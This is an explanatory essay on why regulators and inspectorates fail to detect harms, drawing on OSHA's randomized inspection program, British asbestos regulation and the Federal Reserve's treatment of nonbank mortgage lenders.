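# How Oversight Institutions Lose the Ability to Notice Technological Harms

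## What must happen before an oversight body notices a harm?

An oversight body is a public institution that watches an industry or a technology for harm. Regulators, which write rules and penalize firms that break them, are the best known. Others include inspectorates that visit plants and workplaces, ombudsmen who take up complaints from the public, and testing institutes such as the government bodies that now evaluate AI models. Each has a mandate, which is the set of harms, firms and activities that a statute or policy authorizes or instructs it to look at. Information about a harm passes through the body's case pipeline, the process in which officials receive complaints, reports and inspection findings, open cases from them, and can compare those cases with others.

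An oversight body has "noticed" a harm when an official there has seen that several separate events have a common cause and has told colleagues who can do something about it. The body may still lack the power to stop the harm. A testing institute, for example, may find a dangerous flaw but have no authority to order a repair. Other bodies have the power to look for harms but may not use it regularly. Northwestern IPR's *Why Labor Laws Fail to Protect Workers* (August 2026) describes research for which the political scientist Daniel Galvin and his colleagues surveyed the labor departments of all fifty US states and Washington, D.C. Of the departments with legal power to investigate companies without waiting for a complaint, fewer than half use it regularly.

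### From an injury to a pattern

People can be harmed without knowing it. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided what comes next into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognizing that an experience has injured you. In the article's example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of the work. Asbestosis, a lung disease, became an acknowledged disease and grounds for compensation only once they began to see their condition as a problem. Blaming means holding someone else at fault for the injury and believing that something might be done. A worker who attributes his bad lungs to age has not reached this stage. Claiming means asking the party responsible for a remedy.

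Felstiner and colleagues argue that most experiences drop out early in this sequence. People do not perceive the injury, or do not trace it to anyone, or complain only to family and friends. Felstiner and colleagues suggest that education, work and social networks affect who gets through, and that those responsible may manipulate the information available to the people they have hurt. They conclude that making it easier to bring a claim mainly helps people who already understand what happened to them. The same would hold for a better complaints office.

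The scheme ends with a claim against an employer or a manufacturer. For a public body to hear of the harm, somebody must also report it. Suppose the shipyard worker writes to the health department, but the labor inspectorate is responsible for workplace dust. The health department may forward his letter or simply reply that it cannot help. If the letter reaches the inspectorate, an official decides whether to open a case, and one who sees accidents as the agency's core mission may well decline a letter about slow disease. If the official opens a case, somebody has to describe it. If one clerk files such a letter under "respiratory illness" and another files the next one under "poor ventilation", a later search for asbestos will find neither.

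An official must then compare the cases and recognize that they are related. How hard this is depends partly on how spread out the injured people are. Galvin points out that thousands of people in a mid-century factory did much the same job, that an abuse often affected many of them at once, and that they talked to one another. California's more than 330,000 domestic workers (house cleaners, nannies and home health aides) may never meet anyone else in their line of work. Northwestern IPR reports that about one in five of them earned less than the minimum wage between 2014 and 2023. Each underpaid worker may think the problem is limited to one bad employer, and their isolation makes it nearly impossible for them or for agencies to spot a pattern.

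The official who has seen the pattern still has to pass it upward. *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo, 2019), a legal study of the nineteen largest US federal business regulators, describes how knowledge gets stuck at this stage. Inspectors learn about new technology largely from the firms' staff, who explain it on site, but the inspectors' reports cover violations and omit these explanations. Scientists in the same agency's rule-writing division therefore often do not understand the latest developments, although its inspectors do.

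Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, objected that naming, blaming and claiming have no distinct boundaries, and that many injuries people do not perceive will never enter any record. The second objection matters more here because an agency's files contain only the harms that reached it, so nobody can use them to work out what share of all harms that is. Surveys are of limited help because, as Felstiner and colleagues noted, asking workers about their symptoms is likely to change what they perceive. Some harms can still be found without complaints or surveys. For example, a researcher can read loan contracts to find house buyers injured by unfair loans.

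### Waiting for complaints and going to look

Officials can also read the contracts. An agency that uses complaint-driven enforcement investigates mainly where someone has complained. Proactive inspection means examining firms on a schedule, at random or according to risk, whether or not anyone has complained.

The usual images for these two approaches, "fire alarms" and "police patrols", come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a paper on how the US Congress watches federal agencies. The paper defines a police patrol as oversight in which Congress, on its own initiative, "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" to look for violations of its goals. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) reproduces this definition and gives the yearly hearings on agency budgets as an example. Under the fire-alarm approach,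 Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, accuse agencies of violations and seek remedies. In 2014, for instance, Congress investigated and then passed a law after news outlets and an inspector general reported long waits for care at veterans' health facilities and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists.

McCubbins and Schwartz answered critics who accused Congress of neglecting oversight by arguing that relying on alarms was sensible and more efficient than patrols. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that outsiders can watch more activities, and in more depth, than Congress could on its own.

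Later writers on regulation applied the distinction between patrols and alarms to agencies watching firms, and Van Loo likewise compares front-line regulators to police officers patrolling the streets. The case for relying on alarms is weaker for these agencies. A legislator who wants to satisfy constituents can wait until they are dissatisfied, but a labor inspectorate has a duty to workers who do not know they are ill and so will not raise an alarm.

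When people do complain, regulators can respond strongly. A study described on the London School of Economics blog site (LSE, 2023) covered more than 23,000 Texas facilities regulated under two federal air-pollution programs. Regulators investigated fewer than 3% of the firms in any given month. In the two months after a complaint, the likelihood of an investigation was nearly 75 percentage points higher than in the month before it. This is an association, but its size leaves little doubt that complaints steered the investigators. A plant whose neighbors could not see or smell its emissions therefore had a good chance of avoiding investigation.

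Inspection avoids the early steps, because an inspector can measure the dust in a shipyard even if no worker has named a disease. But the inspector has to visit the right yard and have dust on the list of things to measure. Galvin argues that strong laws reduce violations significantly when agencies also investigate, on their own initiative, industries where they know violations are common, and that neither strong laws nor strong enforcement does so alone. This is good evidence for using inspections against a familiar offense such as underpayment, but weaker evidence for using them against a new harm, since nobody yet knows which industries to pick.

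Officials can sometimes find a new harm by asking for more evidence than the routine requires. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, about a month into her job as an examiner at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received the file on thalidomide, a new sleep aid that some doctors also gave for morning sickness. Her supervisors described the file as routine. She kept demanding more rigorous clinical evidence than the agency normally required, and she withheld approval while the manufacturer contacted the agency more than forty-six times to hurry it along. Van Loo cites an estimate that in Germany alone the drug caused 10,000 cases of death or of shrunken or missing limbs among babies. Any other examiner in her position would have had the same power to refuse approval, so it was her demand for more evidence that made the difference.

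### How much of regulators' work is patrol

Kelsey was what Van Loo calls a regulatory monitor, an agency employee whose core power is to obtain nonpublic information from businesses regularly, outside any legal investigation. Monitors get this information by visiting firms or requiring them to send in records. Bank examiners, meat inspectors and the engineers who check oil rigs are all monitors. In finance, this work is called supervision, which means the continuing examination of a firm by officials who can see its confidential records.

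Van Loo counted monitors and lawyers at all nineteen regulators. At eleven, monitors made up more than 85% of the two groups combined. Five more, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, had a mixture. Only three leaned heavily toward lawyers: the Federal Trade Commission, the National Labor Relations Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles workplace discrimination. None of the three had authority to enter business premises for routine checks.

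Agencies differ in how much they look for violations themselves. The EPA completes more than ten thousand on-site inspections a year. The FDA made 164,696 surprise inspections of tobacco retailers in 2016, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants year-round. But of the 91,503 charges the EEOC investigated in fiscal year 2016, only 245, about a quarter of one percent, were systemic cases it had started itself. Nearly all of its investigations depended on somebody recognizing discrimination and reporting it.

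Van Loo warns that these counts of people and visits do not establish how well an agency watches. A thousand light visits may turn up less than fifty thorough ones. Coverage is thin even at nuclear plants, where one might expect it to be densest. Federal inspectors estimated, in work published in 1989, that close annual government monitoring reached only 1–2% of safety-related activities there. Patrols are also easy to cut, because the public sees little of this work and courts have generally left its extent to the agencies' discretion. A president or an agency head can therefore reduce it with less notice than repealing a rule would attract.

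### A worked example

A hypothetical case shows how losses along the pipeline add up. In it, a new product injures 10,000 people a year. Every number here is made up, although researchers have measured real reporting rates in a few fields.

| Step | Share that gets through | Left per year |
|---|---|---|
| People suffer the harm | – | 10,000 |
| They recognize and report it | 2% | 200 |
| The report reaches the right body | one half | 100 |
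| An official opens a case | one fifth | 20 |
| Staff code it so that it can be matched with others | one half | 10 |

Ten usable cases a year remain. If an official needs five to see the pattern, the expected wait is six months:

**expected wait in years = cases needed ÷ usable cases per year = 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5**

The number of usable cases a year is the number of yearly harms multiplied by the four rates, so halving any one rate doubles the wait. Halving any three leaves 1.25 usable cases a year and lengthens the wait from six months to 5 ÷ 1.25, or four years. The product injures 5,000 people in six months and 40,000 in four years, though each cut may not alarm the manager who makes it. If one rate falls to zero, perhaps because the body no longer opens that kind of case, there are no usable cases and this route never reveals the harm, however well the other steps work.

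The formula assumes that usable cases arrive independently and at a steady average rate, so actual waits vary by chance around the average. With ten usable cases a year, the probability that five arrive within the first year is about 97%. With 1.25 a year it is below 1%, so an office that compares only the current year's cases would almost never have five to compare. Neither assumption holds exactly. A product that is still spreading injures few people at first, which delays the early cases. One newspaper article can also prompt a dozen letters from a single town, and if they all concern one plant, they may suggest that the plant is badly run when the product is at fault.

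The number of cases needed also varies with the illness. Two people with the same very rare tumor may be enough to make a doctor at the agency suspicious, while two hundred with a cough may not. The formula's most generous assumption is that somebody recognizes the pattern as soon as there are enough cases. Any delay in recognition adds to the six months or the four years.

Inspections are a second source of cases. Suppose inspectors visit the places where 1% of the injuries occur, recognize a tenth of those injuries and code them all properly. That adds ten usable cases a year and cuts the expected wait from six months to three. If the complaint route then closes, the wait returns to six months, as long as the inspectors are still looking for this kind of injury.

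## Why are mandates narrowed, and does focus help or hurt detection?

Legislators, courts, ministers and agency heads can all narrow an agency's mandate so far that it stops opening some type of case, which closes the complaint route completely for that type.

A legislature can leave certain firms, workers or products out of a law, and a court can exclude them by interpreting the law narrowly. In 2000 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco products, as Lee recounts in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* (2016), a legal study of how agencies choose among their duties. Congress granted that authority in 2009, and the FDA relies on it to conduct surprise inspections of tobacco retailers. A legislature can also keep a law intact but forbid the agency to spend money on part of it. For decades, Congress has barred the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA),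 the US workplace-safety regulator, from spending its budget on enforcement at most farms with ten or fewer employees. Under preemption, a higher level of government displaces the laws or investigations of a lower one, so a state office may keep receiving complaints it can no longer act on.

Other ways of narrowing a mandate don't require a legislature. An agency head can adopt an internal policy of not investigating some type of case. A government can reorganize, moving a duty to a body that has other priorities. Leaders can also declare a core mission, the part of an agency's legal duties that it treats as central. In 2014 Michael Piwowar, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said he asked himself every morning how he could "advance and defend the SEC's core mission". Lee points out that statutes rarely contain the phrase "core mission". The SEC's founding law of 1934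 allowed it to make rules in the public interest or for the protection of investors, but most people now treat investors as its only concern.

Lack of money is one reason mandates are narrowed. *Regulatory Triage in a Volatile Political Era* (Wiseman, 2017) proposes that an agency that has to make cuts compare its programs by asking how large a risk each one addresses, how well it works, what the statute requires and whether some groups suffer more than others. Such comparisons do not always change what an agency does. The EPA ranked thirty-one environmental problems in 1987 but did not immediately alter its priorities.

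Opponents of regulation also appeal to an agency's core mission, which Lee finds is especially common when they are resisting a proposed rule. For instance, some critics argued that the Federal Trade Commission should not set cybersecurity standards because this was not one of its missions and it lacked the expertise. A federal appeals court upheld the Commission's authority in 2015. If the critics had prevailed, a consumer regulator would have ignored a fairly new technological harm that it had the legal power to address.

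### Narrowed agencies and weakened ones

An agency can also keep its whole mandate but lose the means to carry it out. In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) use the title term for attacks on an agency's staffing, leadership, resources, expertise or reputation. They contrast this with "substantive deregulation", in which officials weaken particular rules, shift enforcement priorities or interpret the law to shrink the agency's jurisdiction. Most of the narrowing described above is substantive deregulation.

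Four years later, Freeman and Jacobs applied the idea to the first weeks of the second Trump administration in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (2025). They reported that the president had fired members of the National Labor Relations Board and the EEOC, leaving both without the quorum they needed for most formal work. He had also fired seventeen inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies. The Justice Department had moved lawyers from environmental enforcement to immigration, and 65,000 federal workers had reportedly accepted an offer to resign with several months' pay. None of these acts changed what the agencies were legally supposed to look for. The same was true in the 1980s when a US savings-and-loan regulator moved an office and lost many of its examiners.

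One way to tell a weakened agency from a narrowed one is to imagine restoring its budget. A weakened agency could then rehire and, after some delay, work through its complaints, while a narrowed agency would have more staff but still could not open cases outside its mandate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was both weakened and narrowed in February 2025, when its new head closed the headquarters and ordered all work to stop. Freeman and Jacobs accept that the two conditions can converge in extreme cases.

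They consider structural deregulation the stealthier of the two, because a rule change typically has to go through public procedures, courts can review it, and the next administration can reverse it. This argument is persuasive when an agency repeals a rule, but much less so when it decides to stop opening some type of case. That decision can attract as little notice as a cut in inspections because, as Lee explains, the Supreme Court presumes that judges should not review an agency's choice not to enforce.

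### The case for focus

Many people narrow mandates because they believe focused agencies work better, and they have good arguments. The management writer Peter Drucker warned in 1980 that a public program that attempts several things at once without setting priorities is bound to fail. His example was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency that tried to satisfy all its constituencies in the 1930s.

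The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave a fuller account in *Bureaucracy* (1989), on which Lee draws heavily. Wilson argued that employees who agree on their core tasks have a "sense of mission". They work hard at those tasks without special rewards, and a manager can give them general instructions and trust them to supply the details. Employees with many unrelated tasks cannot easily keep them all in mind or balance them reasonably.

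Lee adds that related tasks make one another easier. The SEC already regulated shareholder ballots when Congress gave it further authority over them, so its staff knew the subject and cared about the people affected. In Lee's hypothetical, Congress gives the same job to the FDA, whose staff know nothing about corporate elections, have little interest in them, and have no sensible way to weigh them against public health. An agency with one clear purpose also has fewer internal conflicts to settle, and legislators can more easily judge whether it is succeeding.

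These advantages ought to help with detection. A specialist who has read hundreds of similar files should recognize an odd one faster than a generalist who does not know what a normal file looks like. The argument that a broad agency has too little money for each task is weaker. Lee answers that any agency that takes on a task will need money for it, so a shortage is a reason to ask for a larger budget.

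### What a lottery revealed about OSHA's inspections

The best evidence for choosing carefully where to inspect comes from a program that OSHA ran from 1999 to 2014. In most of those years, OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries, and for most of the period it included only those with at least forty employees. It used the injuries that employers reported to draw up a primary list of about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and a secondary list of about 7,000 with the next highest. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, a computer program randomly picked as many as the office could handle.

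Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery as an experiment. They compared 6,977 selections for inspection with 9,164 cases in which the program had passed a workplace over, using the lists for 2001 to 2010 in the twenty-nine states that federal OSHA regulates directly. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (those that keep somebody away from work) over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

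In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) estimated what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections at different workplaces. They used a machine-learning model to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent, based on its size, industry, injuries and inspection history. Inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries could have prevented up to twice as many as OSHA's own lists did. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. They put the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade, worth about $850 million at their estimate of $53,529 in social costs for each serious injury.

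Because the workplaces were chosen by lottery, the 9% figure is strong evidence that inspections work. The doubling is less certain because it estimates the effect of a policy OSHA never tried. Both figures also concern injuries that OSHA already counted. In an appendix on data quality, Johnson and colleagues cite research that found employers report amputations quite accurately but are more likely to misreport hearing loss, chronic injuries and occupational illness. A model trained on such records will direct inspectors toward amputations. It would also miss a disease that takes fifteen years to appear, because the study followed each workplace for only five.

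OSHA's older method of ranking workplaces by injury rate had a similar weakness. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* describes how the method sent inspectors to some firms that complied fully with the rules and missed firms that reported inaccurately or whose workers faced conditions that had not yet caused serious harm. As a partial remedy, OSHA checked the data each year by adding to the inspection list some workplaces that had ignored the survey or reported very low injury rates.

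The study therefore supports focus within a mandate, since all the workplaces OSHA was choosing among remained covered. OSHA drew up new lists every year and also inspected in response to complaints, so a workplace left off one list could still be inspected later, unlike a workplace outside the mandate.

### How a core mission filters attention

Lee objects to the core mission mainly because Congress decides what an agency is for, while the mission usually reflects what the agency did when it was founded. Staff judge later duties by how well they fit the original one and give less attention to those that conflict with it, even though a duty's fit is unrelated to how much harm is at stake.

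The US Forest Service, founded in 1905, saw its job as producing a steady supply of timber. Congress later added wildlife and recreation to the agency's goals, but surveys in the early 1980s found that employees still generally preferred timber production to environmental protection. Wildlife biologists had warned in the 1970s that logging in old forests threatened the spotted owl. The Service was slow to collect information about the owl, and by the 1990s loggers and environmentalists were fighting over it in the national press. Eric Biber, whose case study Lee summarizes, suggests that the missing information might have averted or eased the conflict.

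Lee's other case is the mortgage crisis of 2007. Congress had given the Federal Reserve and other banking agencies power over consumer credit, but they focused mainly on whether banks were sound. They protected consumers largely by enforcing rules on disclosing loan terms. In some areas they claimed exclusive jurisdiction and resisted other regulators who tried to act. The official inquiry into the crisis later called the Federal Reserve's "pivotal failure to stem the flow of toxic mortgages" a prime example of government neglect. The loans that ruined borrowers also damaged banks, so the evidence that the agencies had treated as peripheral would also have helped them keep banks sound.

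When companies leave a demand unmet, another company may step in, but an agency cannot fill a gap this way because it has only the powers the legislature has granted it. Even when two agencies share a field, each may leave the work to the other. Lee accepts that every agency must set priorities and objects only to a filter that does not change when the problems do. Wilson himself warned that employees give less energy to tasks outside their agency's culture and resist new tasks that seem incompatible with it. He added that these effects are more obvious when the sense of mission is stronger. The motivation that makes a focused agency effective therefore also makes it slow to take up new tasks.

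In both of Lee's cases, the law covered the harm, but the agency narrowed its own attention. Asbestos in Britain shows what can happen when the rules themselves are narrow.

### Asbestos in Britain

In February 1928 doctors treated an asbestos worker in hospital for severe fibrosis, or scarring, of the lungs that was not due to tuberculosis. The Factory Department of the Home Office, which employed Britain's factory inspectors, knew of only two earlier deaths that experts had linked to asbestos dust. Its survey of the industry in 1910–11 had found no evidence of a serious hazard. The department then assigned a medical inspector and an engineering inspector to find out whether the new case was rare. Merewether and Price's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (1930) presented their findings.

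Merewether and Price deliberately studied a narrow group of about 2,200 workers, mainly in textile manufacturing, who breathed asbestos almost pure. Workers in many other trades breathed it mixed with other dusts, and nobody could judge the effect of a mixture without first knowing what asbestos did alone. Of the 363 workers whose results they used, 95 had fibrosis caused by asbestos. None of the 89 with less than five years in the work had it, but 17 of the 21 with twenty years or more did. Because they had favored long-serving workers when choosing whom to examine, they estimated a lower rate for the whole group, somewhat less than one in eight. Their study strongly supports the case for focus, because two specialists with a precise question established within about two years what a general survey had missed.

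The same choice left most of the people who handled asbestos uncounted. Merewether and Price thought it impossible to find out how many there were, and added that the figure would not be "of any particular value". They did note that the most important work outside manufacturing was insulating boilers, pipes, engines and parts of ships, and that contractors did much of it on board.

The Asbestos Industry Regulations of 1931 followed from this report. They applied to listed processes, including crushing and mixing asbestos, making textiles and insulation slabs, and dry sawing or grinding in the manufacture of asbestos articles. The list did not mention fitting insulation to boilers or stripping it off. The workers who did this, called laggers, were often employed in shipyards and power stations.

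The UK Supreme Court's *McDonald v National Grid Electricity Transmission Plc* (2014) records how officials understood the limits of these rules. In 1934 the Home Secretary told Parliament that about sixty people had died and that his department attributed all the deaths to exposure before 1931. He added that a 1932 inquiry into "warehouses and certain other processes" had revealed no need to extend the Regulations. In 1949 the Deputy Chief Inspector of Factories thought the Regulations covered mixing asbestos in power stations but not applying or removing insulation. A 1967 factory inspectorate report suggested that they did not apply to lagging at all.

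Percy McDonald collected ash from Battersea power station for his employer in the 1950s, and he sometimes walked through areas where laggers (insulation workers) were mixing asbestos powder with water. He was diagnosed in 2012 with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs that is most often caused by asbestos, and died in 2014. That year the court held, by three votes to two according to Clyde & Co's *Legacy Claims* (2014), that the Regulations had applied to the mixing. Lord Kerr reasoned that the exemption for factories that did such work only occasionally would have been meaningless if the rules covered only asbestos manufacturers, who did it all the time.

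The majority's reading implies that inspectors could have used the 1931 rules against the mixing of asbestos in power stations from the start, so the exclusion came partly from how officials read them. The officials' reading was not absurd, since two of the five judges dissented and other courts had taken the narrow view in the 1990s. Even so, an agency can lose part of its mandate because its staff believe they never had it.

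In 1966 the Minister of Labour announced that he would extend the rules to every industry and process that used asbestos. New regulations followed in 1969 and came into force in 1970.

### What could the inspectors have known?

By 1930 the inspectorate knew that fibrosis depended on how much asbestos dust people breathed and for how many years. It also had a written statement that ship and boiler insulators worked with asbestos. An inspector could reasonably have inferred that these workers were in danger too.

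The inspectorate lacked a supply of cases. Merewether and Price had examined only people who were still at work, with one exception, and they noted that sick workers tended to leave the industry. They wrote that the only reliable test of the precautions would be statistics from regular medical examinations. A trade without such examinations would produce no such statistics, and contractors' crews on ships would have been harder to follow than the staff of a mill. The Home Secretary's reassuring answer in 1934 came only three years after the Regulations, probably too soon for anyone harmed by dust under the new rules to be visibly ill.

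Mesothelioma was much harder to foresee. Its symptoms may take fifty years or more to appear, and the trial judge in McDonald's case found that people in the 1950s and 1960s thought exposures like his were unlikely to pose any real risk. As late as 1976, the government conceded that officials did not know all they needed to about the causes of the disease (Hansard, 1976). We can fairly ask why nobody checked the laggers for fibrosis in the 1930s, but we can't reasonably expect the inspectors of that decade to have predicted mesothelioma.

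It is also hard to say how much damage the exclusion did. *House of Commons DWP Select Committee Inquiry Final Report Published* (2022), the CWU trade union's account of a parliamentary inquiry, mentions extreme exposures in construction and shipbuilding in the middle and later twentieth century, which fits the view that the gap in the rules mattered. But it also cites the heavy use of brown asbestos as a key reason for Britain's very high rate of mesothelioma, and wider rules might have reduced that use only slightly.

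Acre Mill, an asbestos factory owned by Cape in Hebden Bridge, Yorkshire, further weakens the case for narrowing because the rules plainly covered it. The local Member of Parliament, Max Madden, complained that inspectors had not enforced the 1931 Regulations there, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman investigated the years from 1939 to 1970. According to *Asbestos and the legacy of Acre Mill*, a local history, the Ombudsman's 1976 report was very critical of the inspectors. The government accepted the criticisms. A member of the House of Lords said at the time that forty people were known to have died and that 350 more cases might develop over the next fifteen or twenty years. At least six residents who had never worked at the mill had also fallen ill.

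Official records were little help. When Madden asked in 1974 how many people around Hebden Bridge had asbestosis or had died of it, a minister replied that the only relevant information came from a special survey of people receiving disability benefit in February 1971 (Hansard, 1974). The inspectorate had known about the disease for over forty years and had rules written for factories like this one, so a narrow mandate cannot explain why it failed there.

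### Was it capture?

When inspectors are lenient with a factory for thirty years, many people will suspect regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it regulates. Wiseman describes capture as excessive influence by small, wealthy and organized interests, at the expense of a public that has more at stake overall but is too dispersed to organize. Capture can also narrow an agency's mandate, since an industry may lobby for a smaller one. In that case, capture and narrowing are different stages of the same failure.

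*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars diagnose capture too readily. Under its standard, anyone alleging capture must explain what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. An outcome that suits the industry is not sufficient evidence, because a poor or incompetent agency might have produced the same one.

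For the laggers, the difficult part of proving capture is showing that industry acted to have them left out. The conferences between employers and inspectors that informed the 1931 Regulations may arouse suspicion, but they dealt with dust in textile factories, which the Regulations did cover, and the Home Secretary also made changes after hearing from the Trades Union Congress. A historian would want letters or minutes in which firms asked officials to exclude the laggers. Manufacturers did have a stake in insulation work by 1976, when an MP told the Commons that Cape and Turner & Newall were partners in a contracting firm. According to Hansard, the firm had refused its laggers protective clothing and locked them out for ten weeks when they went on strike. This establishes a motive in the 1970s, but it is poor evidence about 1931.

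Even without such letters, an agency's work within its remaining mandate could help separate capture from narrowing. An agency that is only limited by a narrow mandate should do that work well, while a captured agency should be lenient there too. By this test, Acre Mill favors capture, although a shortage of inspectors or too much trust in the factory's managers would look much the same.

Looking at who gains from the neglect also helps distinguish mission focus from capture. An agency absorbed in its core mission will neglect duties that no industry cares about. Lee expects, for example, that agencies will be slow to answer the public's requests for documents. A captured agency should neglect mainly what would cost the industry money. The Forest Service fits either account, because its employees sincerely favored timber and timber companies benefited.

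A third kind of evidence comes from widening the mandate. If the old boundary was the main obstacle, cases should appear soon after officials remove it. By March 1976, British inspectors had successfully prosecuted fifty-one firms for 120 breaches of the new asbestos regulations. But ministers had also introduced strict dust standards and told inspectors to make special visits to every firm covered, and television programs had publicized conditions at Acre Mill. It is therefore unclear whether the wider mandate or these other changes led to the prosecutions. Some penalties were also small. One member of the House of Lords had heard of a Glasgow firm that was fined £20, £30 and £40 for three offenses, when the maximum was £400.

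### Judging from disasters

All of these histories were chosen because something went badly wrong. A reader who knows what happened to the laggers will see the passage about ships in the 1930 report as a warning. An official at the time would have found it in a discussion of manufacturing methods and had other dusts to worry about. Merewether and Price noted that researchers had been concerned mainly with silica, which they called the more important and widespread risk. To judge the inspectors fairly, we would have to consider all the other possible dangers they read about that came to nothing.

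Studying only disasters also exaggerates the effect of narrow mandates. Suppose eighty of a hundred agencies have a narrow mission and twenty have a broad one, and a tenth of each group misses a serious harm. There will be ten scandals, eight at narrow agencies, even though narrowness made no difference. It is realistic to assume that most agencies are narrow, since Biber found "ample anecdotal evidence" that federal agencies systematically pursue fewer goals than Congress has given them. Bodies with ample powers have also failed. The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Australia's ombudsman failed to stop Robodebt, an automated scheme that issued unlawful welfare debts.

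OSHA's lottery avoided this problem because it picked workplaces before anyone knew which would have injuries. Governments don't assign mandates by lottery, so the nearest substitute is to study an agency that stopped taking one kind of case but kept taking others. The cases it kept give some idea of what its staff would have found in the ones it dropped.

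## What happens when an agency stops taking complaints and cases?

In January 1998 the Federal Reserve stopped taking one kind of consumer case while continuing to take others. The Federal Reserve supervises some state-chartered banks and every bank holding company, meaning a company that owns banks. A holding company can own a mortgage lender through its bank or directly. If the bank owns the lender, the bank's regulator examines both regularly. A lender that the holding company owns directly is called a "nonbank subsidiary", and in the 1990s no federal agency routinely examined such lenders to see whether they treated borrowers lawfully.

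Under the new policy, sent to the regional Reserve Banks as letter CA 98-1, the Federal Reserve would not routinely examine nonbank subsidiaries for compliance with consumer law or investigate consumer complaints about them. *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010), a staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, reproduces the Board of Governors' description of the policy. According to the Board, not routinely examining the subsidiaries had been "System practice all along", and the policy only formalized it. The rule on complaints did change practice, because Reserve Banks had until then handled them at their own discretion and now had to send them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

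Congress had expected the Federal Reserve to read such complaints. A Senate committee foresaw that lenders would invent new products to get around the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1994 to curb abusive mortgages. The act therefore required the Federal Reserve to ban unfair practices as it found them, and the committee wrote that it intended the Federal Reserve to "examine complaints" for this purpose.

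### Handing complaints to an agency that did not examine lenders

Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, asked Federal Reserve officials to explain the policy. According to its report *Large Bank Mergers* (1999), they gave three reasons: the main consumer laws made the FTC primarily responsible for these lenders, routine examinations would be costly, and the examinations would be uneven because independent mortgage companies in the same business were not examined at all.

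Each reason is defensible, but the first holds only if the FTC was watching. FTC officials told GAO that the FTC was a law enforcement agency and not a regulator, did not conduct compliance examinations, and had limited resources. From 1996 to 1998, it reached three settlements and issued one complaint under the main law against discrimination in lending. None of these four actions involved a company belonging to a bank holding company.

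GAO also looked at how the Federal Reserve handled six large bank mergers between 1995 and 1998. Community groups could comment on each merger, and the number of letters ranged from 17 to about 1,650. In five of the six cases, groups complained of abusive subprime lending, meaning loans to riskier borrowers at higher rates and fees. One group accused a holding company of placing its mortgage lender outside the bank to escape examination, and called the result a "regulatory blindspot". The FTC did not receive the letters about nonbank lenders. The Federal Reserve contacted the FTC about only one of the mergers in which groups had raised concerns about such lenders, and contacted the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) about none. At the time, HUD was investigating individual complaints against companies involved in three of the six mergers.

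The cases that the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators kept give some idea of what they were missing. The latest examinations of the banks in these mergers had found no illegal discrimination. The Federal Reserve had also used its general powers to investigate two of the nonbank lenders, and found that one lender's pricing practices made minority borrowers pay more. That lender later agreed to pay $4 million into a settlement fund. Two investigations are too few to estimate how common such practices were, especially since the Federal Reserve investigated nonbank lenders only when it already had grounds for suspicion. The banks' clean results are not strong evidence either, because the examinations typically did not cover abusive subprime lending or the steering of minority borrowers to expensive lenders.

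GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve monitor the nonbank lenders and consider examining them if their growth or lending patterns warranted it. The Federal Reserve disagreed, replying that it had recently studied the question at length and concluded that it lacked clear jurisdiction. It did not begin routine examinations, but according to GAO, it later agreed to send HUD and the FTC a statistical analysis of these lenders' mortgages, and in April 2001 it offered to forward comment letters.

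Matthew Lee, who ran a community group in the Bronx, had pressed for a change for years. In *Fed — Big Talk, Little Action*, a 2001 opinion piece in American Banker, he wrote that he had asked two Federal Reserve officials at public events when examinations would begin, and both answered that the Board was considering it. In March 2001 a reporter asked Edward Gramlich, a Board member, whether the Federal Reserve would examine CitiFinancial, Citigroup's subprime lender. Gramlich replied, "There is a bit of a hole there."

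### What the Federal Reserve could still learn

The Federal Reserve had plenty of other information. Lenders reported the race, sex and income of mortgage applicants every year. The Federal Reserve held public hearings on abusive lending in 2000, and it issued guidance on subprime loans with other regulators in 1999 and 2001. In 2002 it required lenders to report prices for some expensive loans. In a 2003 letter, it told Reserve Banks to use surveillance and other information to assess consumer risks at many holding companies with nonbank subsidiaries. The policy also allowed exceptions. In 2004 the Federal Reserve fined Citigroup $70 million over CitiFinancial's subprime lending, after a review that began with Citigroup's purchase of another lender.

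So officials knew that subprime lending could be abusive. The main thing they lacked was access to the loan files. GAO explained that the mortgage data of the 1990s did not identify subprime loans or record borrowers' creditworthiness, so nobody could use the data to tell whether a lender had overcharged people who qualified for a cheaper loan. That information was usually in the lender's own files, which regulators could see only in an examination or an investigation. The Federal Reserve's answer to GAO had therefore amounted to sending inconclusive statistics to two agencies that did not conduct examinations.

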